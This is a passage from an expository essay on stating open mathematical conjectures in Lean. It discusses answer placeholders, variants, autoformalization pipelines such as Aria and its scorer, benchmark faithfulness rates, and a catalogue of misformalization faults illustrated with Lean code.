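Here `sInf` is the infimum, which for a non-empty set of natural numbers is its least element, and `h` is a proof from earlier in the file that some n satisfies P. The two Mathlib lemmas state that the infimum of a non-empty set of natural numbers belongs to the set and that no element is smaller. So this solution passes whenever mathematicians can show that some n works, which is common when they have an upper bound and want the exact value. The kernel is right to accept it, because the least n with P(n) is the infimum of the set of n with P(n), but the answer only restates the question without giving the number.

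Sometimes even `h` is unnecessary. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find a number of colours called the chromatic number of the plane, and an early Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* had the form "chromatic number = `answer(sorry)`". A solver could answer "the chromatic number" and would then only have to prove that this number equals itself.

A person therefore has to judge whether an answer is informative. Google DeepMind called this "a job for human mathematicians, not Lean alone", and *Formal Conjectures* now allows that a sufficiently capable AI system might do it. A mechanical rule helps only in simple cases. Olšák suggested checking that an answer is a literal number, which would reject the infimum, but Böving did not want Comparator to be extensible in this way. The rule would also reject good answers. Erdős and Szekeres conjectured that 2^(n−2) + 1 is the smallest number of points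 in the plane, with no three on a line, that must include the corners of a convex n-gon. This answer is clearly informative, but it is a formula rather than a literal number. Other cases are harder to judge. "The number of primes below 10^30" describes a definite number that a computer could in principle find, but most mathematicians would want the digits.

Even when a person judges the answer, the checker must let the solver change the answer's definition while keeping everything else fixed. Morrison's *def-hole minimal example* gives a small test of this for LeanEval, a public leaderboard of Lean tasks. The solver must supply a natural number `foo` and a proof that `foo = 37`.

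The formalizer also has to fix the type of the answer beforehand. The expression `1 / 2 * 2` is 1 in the rationals and 0 in the natural numbers, and Lean uses both sides of an equation to infer which type of number it contains. A solver could therefore complete `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` with either the rational number 1 or the natural number 0 and get a true equation, so the choice of answer would change the question. A declaration such as `def foo.answer : ℚ := sorry` prevents this, because the equation then refers to a rational number before anyone has proposed a value.

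The choice of type can also exclude the right answer. In the example of the least n, the answer must be a natural number. If no n satisfies P, the solver cannot enter the true answer, "there isn't one", and the theorem cannot be proved for any number. A cautious formalizer either allows an extra value for this case or asks separately whether such an n exists.

### Splitting a question into several conjectures

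A formalizer can avoid judging answers by writing a separate conjecture for each possible answer. Adamczewski and Bloom needed every task in their Erdős benchmark to be a conjecture to prove or disprove, so they split the Hadwiger–Nelson question, which asks for the chromatic number of the plane, into three conjectures, one each for exactly 5, 6 and 7 colours. Each number is part of the trusted statement, so a solver cannot just restate the question by answering "the chromatic number". The method works here only because mathematicians had already ruled out every other value.

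Proving one of the three conjectures refutes the other two, but refuting one leaves the others open. *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model proved that the chromatic number is not 5. A Lean proof of this would refute the conjecture that it is 5 but leave open whether it is 6 or 7. The split therefore gives credit for partial progress, but two conjectures, that five colours suffice and that six suffice, would have provided the same information.

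Some problems already come in parts. Erdős Problem 713 concerns the largest number of edges that a graph on n vertices can have without containing a given bipartite graph G. The first part asserts that this number always grows like c·n^α for some constants c and α, and the second that α is always rational. Adamczewski and Bloom stated these as separate conjectures. They worded the second as a claim about any α that arises in the first, so it makes sense even if the first is false. For three other multi-part problems, they included only one part of each.

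### Variants and special cases

Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute*, the collection's rules for contributors, calls for one problem per file but allows variants and special cases in the same file. For example, the file for the Hadamard conjecture can contain the general statement, the first open case, and the cases up to k = 166, which mathematicians have already settled.

The solved cases are there partly to catch errors that would also affect the open ones. Firsching explains that they stress-test the definitions and take little extra effort once the definitions exist. If a prover refutes a case that mathematicians know to be true, something in the file is wrong. In the same thread, Paul Lezeau also recommended adding a formal proof that the Bateman–Horn conjecture, on how often several polynomials take prime values together, implies an older conjecture of Schinzel, because writing such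 a proof often exposes a mistake in one of the statements.

Variants also record how much a result settles. Proving a statement also proves any weaker variants, and disproving it also disproves any stronger ones. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their prover on Erdős Problem 26, it disproved a weaker variant posed by Gérald Tenenbaum, and therefore the original too. A proof of that variant would have left the original open. If the file contained only the original, a prover might still find the result, but the file would have no statement of the stronger conclusion.

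### When the source is ambiguous

Prose often allows more than one reading, and a formalizer who picks one without comment may pick the wrong one. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to include several formal versions of a single informal claim. For example, the first part of Erdős Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of natural numbers, which is roughly the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set, as N grows. This share may not approach a single value, so mathematicians distinguish an upper density (the limit of its peaks), a lower density (the limit of its troughs), and an exact density, which exists only if the two agree. As Adamczewski and Bloom recount, the prover of Tsoukalas and colleagues disproved the exact-density version and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version remains open. If the file had included only one version, the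 recorded result would have depended on which density the formalizer chose.

For a scored list, however, several readings give a prover several chances at one problem, and the easiest will probably be solved first. Bloom avoided this by keeping only the question closest to each problem's spirit. For Problem 138, for example, the benchmark includes only the question of whether W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity. Here W(k) is the van der Waerden number, the smallest N for which every two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to N contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Choosing this way requires someone who knows the problem's history, and a library that accepts statements from volunteers may not have such a person for every entry.

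If the author is alive, the formalizer can ask what an unclear statement means. Seewoo Lee, a contributor in Firsching's thread, was formalizing a conjecture about quantum gates when he noticed that the paper introduced a quantity ε but never used it in the claim. Another reader checked the surrounding pages and agreed, and Lee decided to write to the authors. A reader might pass over an unused ε, but a formalizer working in Lean has to either declare it or leave it out.

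### Building definitions that Mathlib lacks

The DeepMind collection keeps definitions that Mathlib lacks in a directory called FormalConjecturesForMathlib, and contributors later offer them to Mathlib. *Formal Conjectures* traces the practice to the liquid tensor experiment, an earlier Lean project that kept a similar folder. The directory can also hold definitions that Mathlib added after the version the collection uses. Lee needed the definition of a certain subfield of a number field, which Mathlib had added two weeks earlier. Wieser told him that contributors could copy very small definitions, of about ten lines, into the directory with a link to their origin.

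A definition in Mathlib usually comes with theorems about it and with users who would notice if it were wrong. A new definition starts with neither, and an error in it affects every conjecture that uses it. The Ramanujan tau function, which the contributors in Firsching's thread discussed at length, illustrates the choices. One obtains τ(n) by expanding the infinite product

X · (1 − X)^24 · (1 − X²)^24 · (1 − X³)^24 · …

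and reading off the coefficient of X^n. The collection defined it this way, close to the original mathematics, but the contributors then had trouble computing anything from the definition, and the simple fact that τ(2) = −24 still ended in `sorry`. Alex Kontorovich pointed out that only the factors with exponents below n affect τ(n), so a finite product would do and would be much easier to compute.

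The finite version is also easy to get wrong. In Lean, the standard range of numbers below n starts at 0, and the factor for 0 is (1 − X^0)^24 = 0. Using that range would make the whole product zero, so τ(n) would be 0 for every n. Lehmer's open conjecture that τ(n) is never 0 would then be trivially false, although its statement would look correct. A test lemma that τ(2) = −24 would catch the mistake.

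A definition can also be sound by itself but make a theorem that uses it false. Gromov's theorem is that a finitely generated group, one whose elements all come from combining finitely many, has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent. Kontorovich noticed that a version in another Lean project did not assume the group was finitely generated and included that requirement only in the definition of polynomial growth. This made the formal theorem false. An infinite sum of two-element groups is commutative and therefore virtually nilpotent, but it does not meet the definition of polynomial growth because it is not finitely generated. The lecture notes behind the formal version had stated the missing assumption a few lines before the theorem.

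### Conjectures that the axioms may not settle

Prove-or-disprove fails for a conjecture that is independent of Lean's axioms, because neither the conjecture nor its negation can be proved. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is also independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

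Adamczewski and Bloom note that the chromatic number of the plane might be independent of ZFC. In that case, Lean could still prove that the number is 5, 6 or 7, but not which. The uninformative answer "the chromatic number" would still pass.

A proof that a conjecture is independent is a theorem about what the axioms can prove, so a prover cannot submit it as a proof of either P or ¬P. The format also excludes some other results that mathematicians value. If someone showed that a conjecture implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, but it would receive no credit in their benchmark. *Formal Conjectures* plans to let users vote on whether they expect a conjecture to be true, false or independent of ZFC. The votes would record opinions, but a prover's score would still not distinguish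 an independent conjecture from one that is merely hard.

Some conjectures, such as Erdős–Straus, must be true if they are independent of Lean's axioms. For any particular n, only finitely many triples of denominators could work, so if the conjecture failed at some n, Lean could in principle confirm the failure by checking them all. If Lean's axioms cannot refute the conjecture, it therefore has no counterexample and is true, even if no prover can ever replace the `sorry` with a proof.

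## Having a language model write the statement

A language model that writes a formal statement has to make the same choices about types, quantifiers and definitions as a human formalizer. Automatic translation is older than large language models. Qingxiang Wang, Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban published first experiments with neural translation of mathematics in 2018. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues gave a general language model a few worked examples in its prompt and had it translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. They also used the translated statements to train provers, as Jiang and colleagues note in their survey. Later researchers trained specialised translators on large sets of paired prose and Lean. Even so, human experts translated the problems for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which earned the equivalent of a silver medal on the 2024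 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Jiang and colleagues require that the proof assistant accept a translation and that the translation preserve the intended mathematics. Lean checks the first requirement automatically in seconds. Most of the difficulty is in the second, which a person or another model must check by reading the statement.

### From prose to a compiled statement

*Aria* (Wang, Xie et al., 2025) describes a pipeline of the same name that contains most of the steps in current use. One of its examples is a conjecture in commutative algebra that for every Noetherian commutative local ring R with maximal ideal m, there is a module W such that mW ≠ W and every system of parameters for R is a regular sequence on W. Each of these terms has a definition that depends on other definitions, and a translator needs all of them in Lean before it can state the conjecture.

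The model starts from the problem as written in prose. If that text contains a typo or omits a condition, later steps usually have nothing to check it against, because they all use the same text. A model may recognise the problem and silently supply what is missing, but it may supply the wrong thing.

Aria first breaks the statement into concepts and looks up each one in Mathlib with the search engine LeanSearch. LeanSearch returns a ranked list of definitions with English descriptions, and a language model picks the one that fits or decides that none does. If none fits, Aria breaks the concept into the simpler concepts its definition uses and searches for those. It stops when every branch ends in something Mathlib already has. For the conjecture above, Mathlib had the Krull dimension of a ring, a measure of its size, but Aria wrote its own definition of a system of parameters.

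Mathlib changes constantly, and a model that relies on memory will use names that no longer exist or never did. Looking definitions up prevents this common failure, but the search can return a definition with the right name and a slightly different meaning. It can also miss a definition that Mathlib contains, and the model then writes a new one that nobody has tested.

Drafting then runs in the opposite direction, from the simplest missing definition up to the conjecture. At each stage the model receives the Lean code for the concepts directly below, writes the next definition, and submits it to Lean. If Lean reports an error, the model gets the message and the failed code and tries again. This loop is very effective at removing invented names, missing arguments and mismatched types. Wang and colleagues report that performance collapsed on their harder test sets without it.

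The loop's weakness is that a repair only has to compile. Köthe's conjecture, an open problem about rings, shows how a plausible repair could go wrong. An ideal is a subset of a ring closed under addition and under multiplication by elements of the ring, either on one side (a left or right ideal) or on both (a two-sided ideal). An ideal is nil if every element has a power equal to zero. Köthe conjectured that a ring with no non-zero nil two-sided ideal has no non-zero nil one-sided ideal either.

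Wang and colleagues gave this conjecture to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a draft using a predicate called `IsNil`. Mathlib has no such predicate, so the draft did not compile. A repair loop would prompt the model to define it. If the model confused nil ideals with nilpotent ones, where a single power of the whole ideal is zero, the error message would disappear, but the draft would no longer state the open conjecture. It would state the corresponding claim for nilpotent ideals, a textbook exercise with a proof of a few lines.

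A second translator, Goedel-Formalizer-V2, produced a version that compiled at once. With its variables renamed, and with a complete proof added on the last line, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem koethe (R : Type*) [Ring R] :
    (∀ I : Ideal R, I ≠ ⊥ → ∃ x ∈ I, ¬ IsNilpotent x) →
      (∀ J : Ideal R, J ≠ ⊥ → ∃ x ∈ J, ¬ IsNilpotent x) ∧
      (∀ K : Ideal R, K ≠ ⊥ → ∃ x ∈ K, ¬ IsNilpotent x) :=
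  fun h => ⟨h, h⟩
```

The symbol ⊥ is the zero ideal, so each bracket means that every non-zero ideal contains an element that is not nilpotent. I was supposed to be a two-sided ideal, J a left ideal and K a right ideal, but the model gave all three the type `Ideal R`. The hypothesis and both conclusions are therefore the same statement, and Lean accepts a proof that repeats the hypothesis twice.

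The example also shows how easily people make this kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues explain the fault by saying `Ideal R` means only two-sided ideals, but in Mathlib it means left ideals. The theorem is trivial on either reading, but a formalizer who trusted that explanation could misstate another conjecture about non-commutative rings.

### Several candidates and a judge

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a pipeline can sample several translations of the same problem and keep the best. This works well against compile errors, because only one translation has to compile, but it helps much less with meaning. Wang and colleagues ran Goedel-Formalizer-V2 on FATE-H, a set of problems from algebra final exams, and counted a problem as compiled if any attempt compiled. With one attempt per problem, 35% compiled and 27% also passed a check that the translation kept the problem's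 meaning. With 128 attempts, 91% compiled, but only 43% passed the check.

A further step must therefore choose between the candidates that compile, or reject them all. Aria does this with AriaScorer, a program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It splits the prose into separate assumptions and conclusions, compares each with the matching part of the Lean statement, and labels the pair a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. It then combines the labels into a score between 0 and 1. A single major inconsistency makes the score 0, and minor ones lower it gradually. The operator sets the threshold for acceptance.

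Before making the comparison, AriaScorer extracts every Mathlib term in the statement and looks up its definition. Without that lookup, a model tends to interpret a term by its name. It may treat Mathlib's definition as identical to the textbook one, or miss a condition that the definition already contains.

To measure the effect, an algebra PhD candidate who had contributed to Mathlib labelled 69 of Aria's compiled statements as faithful or not, and a second expert with the same credentials checked the labels. They judged 52 faithful and 17 unfaithful. At a strict threshold of 0.9, AriaScorer approved 2 of the 17 unfaithful statements. A version without the lookup, Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of an earlier scorer, approved 10.

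The strict setting also rejected 10 faithful statements. At a threshold of 0, AriaScorer rejected only 2 of these but approved 5 of the unfaithful ones. The strict setting is usually better for a benchmark, because a rejected statement only requires another attempt, while a proof of an unfaithful statement may be mistaken for a solution to the open problem. Of the 44 statements the strict setting approved, 2 were still unfaithful. At the same rate, a collection of 500 approved statements would contain about 23 unfaithful ones.

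Sampling makes this worse, because a pipeline that keeps sampling until the judge approves something will tend to select the mistakes the judge misses. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2 of every 17 unfaithful statements, and a model produces ten unfaithful translations of one hard problem. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that it approved at least one of the ten would be about 71%. The candidates resemble each other, so the errors are unlikely to be independent and the figure is only a guide.

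Some translators are trained with language models as judges. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of Kimina, a family of models for Lean, rewarded translations that a panel of language models approved unanimously, and that Lean experts validated the process. This should train a model to produce translations that do more than compile. It may also train the model to make errors that the panel misses, so someone outside the panel needs to evaluate the translator.

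### Compile rates and faithfulness rates

Wang and colleagues compared Aria with four other models on three sets of problems. ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics, FATE-H has the algebra exam problems, and FATE-X has harder algebra from PhD qualifying exams and the research literature. The "compiles" figures in the table are the percentage of problems for which Lean accepted a statement. The "faithful" figures are the percentage for which the statement compiled and AriaScorer approved it at the strict threshold.

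| System | ProofNet: compiles | ProofNet: faithful | FATE-H: compiles | FATE-H: faithful | FATE-X: compiles | FATE-X: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria | 91.6 | 68.5 | 89 | 71 | 69 | 44 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 128 attempts | – | – | 91 | 43 | 63 | 24 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 1 attempt | 59.6 | 32.0 | 35 | 27 | 27 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 attempt | 55.8 | 27.8 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 21 |
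| Herald, 1 attempt | 48.5 | 18.3 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 70.4 | 24.7 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The compile rate is a poor substitute for the faithfulness rate, even for ranking systems. On FATE-H, Goedel-Formalizer-V2 with 128 attempts compiled slightly more problems than Aria, but Aria's faithfulness rate was 28 points higher. Kimina had the second-highest compile rate on ProofNet and the second-lowest faithfulness rate. Its developers trained it on ProofNet, so even those figures may overstate its ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to compile most of the FATE-H problems, but AriaScorer approved nearly nine-tenths of the statements that did compile. A general model of that period seems to have handled the mathematics better than it handled Mathlib, while the reverse was true of the specialised translators.

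The single-attempt rows give Aria an unfair advantage, because it calls a model many times for each problem, 17.7 times on average on FATE-X. The 128-attempt row is a better comparison, because Goedel-Formalizer-V2 still did worse than Aria with about seven times as many calls.

AriaScorer produced all the faithfulness figures in the table, and the team that built it also built the winning system. On FATE-X, AriaScorer approved 44 of Aria's statements, whereas the experts considered 52 faithful, so the published 44% is probably too low. A quarter of the statements that compiled were still unfaithful. Wang and colleagues tested the scorer only on Aria's output, so its error rate on the other systems' statements could be higher or lower.

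For the test most relevant to open problems, Wang and colleagues checked the translations by hand. They used 14 conjectures from a Wikipedia list of homological conjectures in commutative algebra, which the mathematician Melvin Hochster compiled. Aria got 6 right, or 42.9%. Every other system scored zero, including Goedel-Formalizer-V2 with 128 attempts. The sample is too small and narrow for a precise estimate, but the zeros are informative because the same systems had translated a fair number of exam problems.

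These results date from October 2025, and newer general models very likely do better. Jiang and colleagues point out that published systems use different tasks and evaluators, so a 70% from one paper and a 60% from another may not be comparable. To interpret either figure, a reader has to know which problems were used and who or what judged the meaning of the formal statements.

### Why research problems are harder

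Competition problems mostly concern numbers, polynomials, inequalities and plane figures. Mathlib has long had definitions for these, and a model's training data includes thousands of Lean examples that use them. A research conjecture may concern an object that appears in only a few dozen papers. If Mathlib lacks a definition of it, the model has to write one, and often has to write others it depends on. Each new definition is another chance for error. If a model got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a statement that needed ten of them would be right only about 60% of the time.

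Aria's results on the homological conjectures suggest that much of the difficulty is in managing this chain. When Wang and colleagues removed the decomposition step, which breaks a statement into concepts, the number of correct translations fell from six to one. It fell to zero without the search of Mathlib. Removing the decomposition step mattered less on easier sets, where most statements use a few familiar definitions.

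Conjectures about integer sequences rarely need such chains, so a model's success on them is weak evidence of how well it would translate a conjecture in algebraic geometry.

Research writing also leaves more unsaid, because specialists write for other specialists, who know which trivial cases to ignore. *Formal Conjectures* gives Erdős Problem 978 as an example. The problem originally asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n. A number is m-power-free if no prime raised to the power m divides it. Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed extra conditions. The revised problem requires that k > 3, that k is not a power of two, and that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

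Two of these conditions only exclude cases in which the answer is obviously no. If k = 3, then k − 2 = 1, and a number is 1-power-free only if no prime divides it. So f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, and a cubic polynomial takes these values for only a few n. Likewise, if some p^(k−2) divides every value of f, then no value is (k−2)-power-free. A number theorist would ignore both cases without comment. But a model that translated the original sentence word for word would produce a statement about all such polynomials, which a prover could refute with one of these cases.

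A model can sometimes supply such conditions from its general knowledge, but a judge that compares the result with the source may count the addition as an inconsistency. A strict judge is therefore likely to rate the literal translation higher, even though it is wrong in this case.

Finally, an open problem usually has no trusted formal version to compare a translation against. Early work on autoformalization scored translations with BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference. A better method, which Wang and colleagues describe as widely adopted, is to look for a formal proof that the translation and the reference are equivalent. This tolerates differences in wording and catches changes in meaning. Both methods require a correct formal statement, and if one already existed, there would be little need for the translation. Developers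 can therefore test a translator on old problems that have references, but for new conjectures they have to rely on expert reading or a model's judgement.

### How the OEIS and Erdős statements were made

The two main benchmarks of open problems with machine-written statements used different safeguards. For the integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues relied on their Gemini-based agent, and they dropped eight of its 500 translations because they stopped working after a Lean upgrade. A Lean statement depends on particular versions of Lean and Mathlib, so even a correct translation needs maintenance.

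Before the prover could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove test lemmas showing that the formal definition of each sequence produced the terms listed in the OEIS. This check took the place of having someone read all 492 statements before the prover started.

For example, these lemmas can detect a wrong starting index in a formal statement of Sun's conjecture about the numbers 2^k − k. Here a(n) is the smallest m such that the first m of the numbers leave every possible remainder when divided by n. Starting from k = 1, the numbers are 1, 2, 5, 12, 27 and so on, so a(2) = 2 and a(3) = 4. If a model mistakenly started from k = 0, the list would begin 1, 1, 2, and a(2) would be 3. The prover could not then prove the test lemma a(2) = 2, and somebody would find the mistake.

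The lemmas do not cover the rest of the conjecture, that a(n) < 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. Mathlib's `Nat.nth` counts from 0, so `Nat.nth Nat.Prime n` gives the prime after the one Sun meant. A translation with this mistake would state a weaker bound, and every test lemma about a(n) would still hold. Test lemmas are therefore good evidence that the sequence is defined correctly, but almost no evidence that the claim about it is translated correctly.

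People reviewed the successes, and 44 proved conjectures passed. Adamczewski takes this to mean that reviewers checked only those 44 and found no misformalizations. It could equally mean that the prover resolved more than 44 and the reviewers discarded the rest. The translations look very reliable in the first case, but in the second we can't infer the error rate from the 44, because reviewers had already removed any faulty statements.

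Even on the favourable reading, the other 448 statements remain in doubt. Adamczewski also found a different kind of fault when he rechecked one model's solutions with Comparator. It rejected solutions that his previous checker had accepted, for five conjectures whose Lean statements had what he calls "an unusual defect". Five out of 492 is about 1%, but that counts only one kind of defect, and only among statements this model had resolved.

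Epoch AI needed far fewer translations for FrontierMath Erdős because the Google DeepMind collection supplied the statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's pipeline produced the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed.

Bloom's review can catch errors that test lemmas and AriaScorer would miss. He knows the history of the problems, so he can tell when a literal translation makes a question trivial or when the printed wording differs from what Erdős intended. His review makes the 18 statements more trustworthy than a typical machine translation, but it does not show that the pipeline is accurate, because one cannot tell from a list of approved statements how many drafts needed correction first.

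That assurance takes more work as the set grows. One mathematician can carefully read 18 statements in his own field. For the 492 integer sequences, a reviewer would have to look up hundreds of unfamiliar definitions, and no single person would know all the subjects covered by the 1,924 conjectures that a model extracted from recent preprints.

### AI-assisted contributions to the DeepMind collection

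The DeepMind collection has faced the same problem continuously. Contributors wrote its early statements entirely by hand, and core Mathlib maintainers and outside experts in formalization audited the initial problems before the first public release in May 2025. *Formal Conjectures* reports that most of the recent submissions involve AI tools, from coding assistants that edit Lean files to complete autoformalization systems.

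The maintainers allow this and have adapted to it. The collection includes a file, AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding assistants on how to write a contribution. Automatic checks reject submissions that lack the required subject tags or documentation, but do not examine the mathematics. Every submission still needs approval from human reviewers who have experience with Lean and know the relevant field.

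Statements now take much less work to write, so reviewers' time is probably scarcer. Reviewers also use language models, to compare a Lean statement with its source, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove submissions before the maintainers accept them. AlphaProof's attempts are useful because they do not depend on how anyone reads the prose. If it quickly proves a conjecture that specialists have failed to settle, the formal statement is probably wrong.

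A language model's comparison is less independent. If the contributor and the reviewer use models with similar training, both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the check will then agree with the draft despite the error. The human reviewer adds most by returning to the original paper before looking at the model's conclusion.

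## How a formal statement comes to say the wrong thing

*Formal Conjectures* classifies misformalizations by where the fault lies. At the translation level, the original prose is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer made a mistake in putting it into Lean. At the underspecified level, the prose is accurate but omits a detail that Lean requires. At the source level, the prose doesn't express what its author intended. The paper divides these three levels into six types and counts 291 cases that contributors have fixed.

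| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer wrote a wrong quantifier or connective, or left out a stated hypothesis | 140 (48.1%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 (35.4%) |
| Translation | Syntactic | The formalizer misjudged how Lean reads a piece of notation | 9 (3.1%) |
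| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on something that experts take for granted | 23 (7.9%) |
| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5.2%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation faults account for 252 of the 291. They are also the easiest to repair for someone who knows Lean but not the subject, because the correct meaning is in the prose. Someone repairing a source fault may have to find the original publication and know the field well enough to see what its author intended.

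The counts cover only faults that somebody found and fixed. Dividing 291 by the collection's 7,559 statements gives 3.8%, but this is not an error rate because it leaves out every fault still in the files. The mix of fault types also depends on how people look for them. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the collection and inspect what it proves and disproves, which exposes faults that make a problem easy but not those that leave it as hard as before. Source faults are probably undercounted too, since few people can recognise them.

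### Faults in the translation

Erdős Problem 1054 provides a syntactic example. List the divisors of a number m in increasing order and add up the first few. Let f(n) be the smallest m for which some sum of this kind equals n. For instance, f(7) = 4, because 7 = 1 + 2 + 4. One part of the problem asks whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite, which amounts to asking whether f(n)/n exceeds every bound. Leaving out the answer placeholder, the two versions are:

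```lean
-- wrong
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
-- corrected
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
```

Here `EReal` is the type of real numbers together with plus and minus infinity, and `⊤` is plus infinity. In the wrong version the bracket closes too late, so the function maps each n to the proposition "f(n)/n equals infinity" instead of to the number f(n)/n. Lean accepts this because Mathlib also defines upper limits for sequences of propositions, and such a limit is true when infinitely many of the propositions are true. The question therefore becomes whether f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n. It never does, so the answer is no, however fast f grows.

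Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1054*, a documentation page from November 2025, has the same misplaced bracket. It also asserts that some set A of density 1 exists but never uses A. A contributor probably copied this clause from the previous part of the problem, which concerns almost all n. The clause is harmless because the set of all natural numbers has density 1.

The rounding division in the Erdős–Straus example is a semantic fault. Another appeared in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

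```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)              -- wrong
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)    -- corrected
```

In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients beyond its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies a definition that requires the coefficient for every i to be odd, not even 1 + X. Under that definition, a conjecture about every polynomial with odd coefficients would be vacuously true because nothing meets its hypothesis, and a conjecture that some such polynomial exists would be false.

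The natural number 0 caused a similar problem in a definition of polynomial growth for groups. The growth function counts the group elements that one can write as a product of at most n generators or their inverses. A group has polynomial growth if, for some finite generating set S, constants C and d bound this count:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d    -- wrong
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d    -- corrected
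```

At n = 0 the count is 1, because the empty product gives the identity element. The right-hand side is 0 unless d = 0, since Lean defines 0^0 as 1. The wrong version can therefore hold only when d = 0, which makes the bound a constant, so only finite groups qualify. The integers under addition are excluded, although their count with the single generator 1 is only 2n + 1.

This definition would make the formal statement of Gromov's theorem false. The theorem says that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent. The difficult direction, from polynomial growth to virtual nilpotence, would become trivial, because only finite groups would satisfy the definition and every finite group is virtually nilpotent. The other direction would be false, because the integers are virtually nilpotent but would not satisfy the definition.

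The definition in Erdős Problem 274 went wrong because a Mathlib term has a more general meaning than its name suggests. The problem asks whether one can split a group into several cosets of different sizes, where a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. The formalizer used Mathlib's `Partition`:

```lean
theorem erdos_274 (G : Type*) [Group G] (hG : 1 < ENat.card G) :
    (∃ (P : Partition (⊤ : Subgroup G)),
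      1 < P.parts.ncard ∧
      (∀ A ∈ P.parts, ∃ (s : G) (H : Subgroup G), s • (H : Set G) = A) ∧
      P.parts.Pairwise fun A B => #A ≠ #B) ↔ answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

`Partition` requires the parts to combine into the whole. Sets combine by union, but subgroups combine into the subgroup they generate, which can be much larger than their union. In the integers modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4}, which have different sizes, form a `Partition` because they meet only in 0 and together generate the whole group. They don't partition the group as a set, because both contain 0 and neither contains 1 or 5.

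Because the formalizer also introduced G before the colon, the task was impossible. A solver who answered True would have had to find such a partition for every group with more than one element, and the group of two elements has none. With False, the integers modulo 6 are a counterexample. The corrected version drops `Partition` and defines an exact covering directly. These are its two main conditions:

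```lean
disjoint : (Set.univ (α := ι)).PairwiseDisjoint
  fun (i : ι) => reps i • (parts i : Set G)
covers : ⋃ i, reps i • (parts i : Set G) = Set.univ
```

The symbol `⋃` is an ordinary union of sets, so the cosets must now contain every element of the group. The contributors also moved G inside the existence claim.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 274* also used the wrong definition, `Partition`, in two other statements. One was the Herzog–Schönheim conjecture, that two of the subgroups in any such splitting have the same index. The other was the conjecture's case for finite abelian groups, which mathematicians have settled. The integers modulo 6 are a counterexample to both formal versions, because the two subgroups above have indices 3 and 2. Refuting the settled case with a prover would have exposed the fault. Google DeepMind's *Herzog–Schönheim conjecture* now uses the definition of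 an exact covering.

Misrepresentation is the most common type, and many cases have little to do with Lean's peculiarities. In one, the formalizer left out a hypothesis that was in the prose, which made the statement disprovable. In another, the formal statement of Erdős Problem 944 had a misplaced quantifier. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed so that neighbouring vertices differ, and a vertex or set of edges is critical if removing it lowers that number. The problem is whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with chromatic number k in which every vertex is critical but every critical set of edges has more than r members.

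```lean
-- wrong
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
-- corrected
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

Lean adds a variable declared near the top of a file to the beginning of every theorem that mentions it. V, the type of vertices, was such a variable, so the wrong version fixes the vertices first and then requires graphs on them with every chromatic number from 4 upwards. If V has ten elements, no graph on V needs eleven colours. An infinite V also fails. By a theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős, an infinite graph that needs k colours has a finite part that already needs k, so the vertices outside that part are not critical. The answer to the formal question is therefore no for every V. The intended question is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 944* lists the case k = 4, r = 1 as open and traces the r = 1 question to a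 conjecture that Dirac made in 1970.

### Faults that begin in the source

Problem 58 on Ben Green's list takes two sets A and B of numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It asks whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 58* has an early Lean version that required this for every N ≥ 1:

```lean
-- wrong
∀ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
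-- corrected
∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop,
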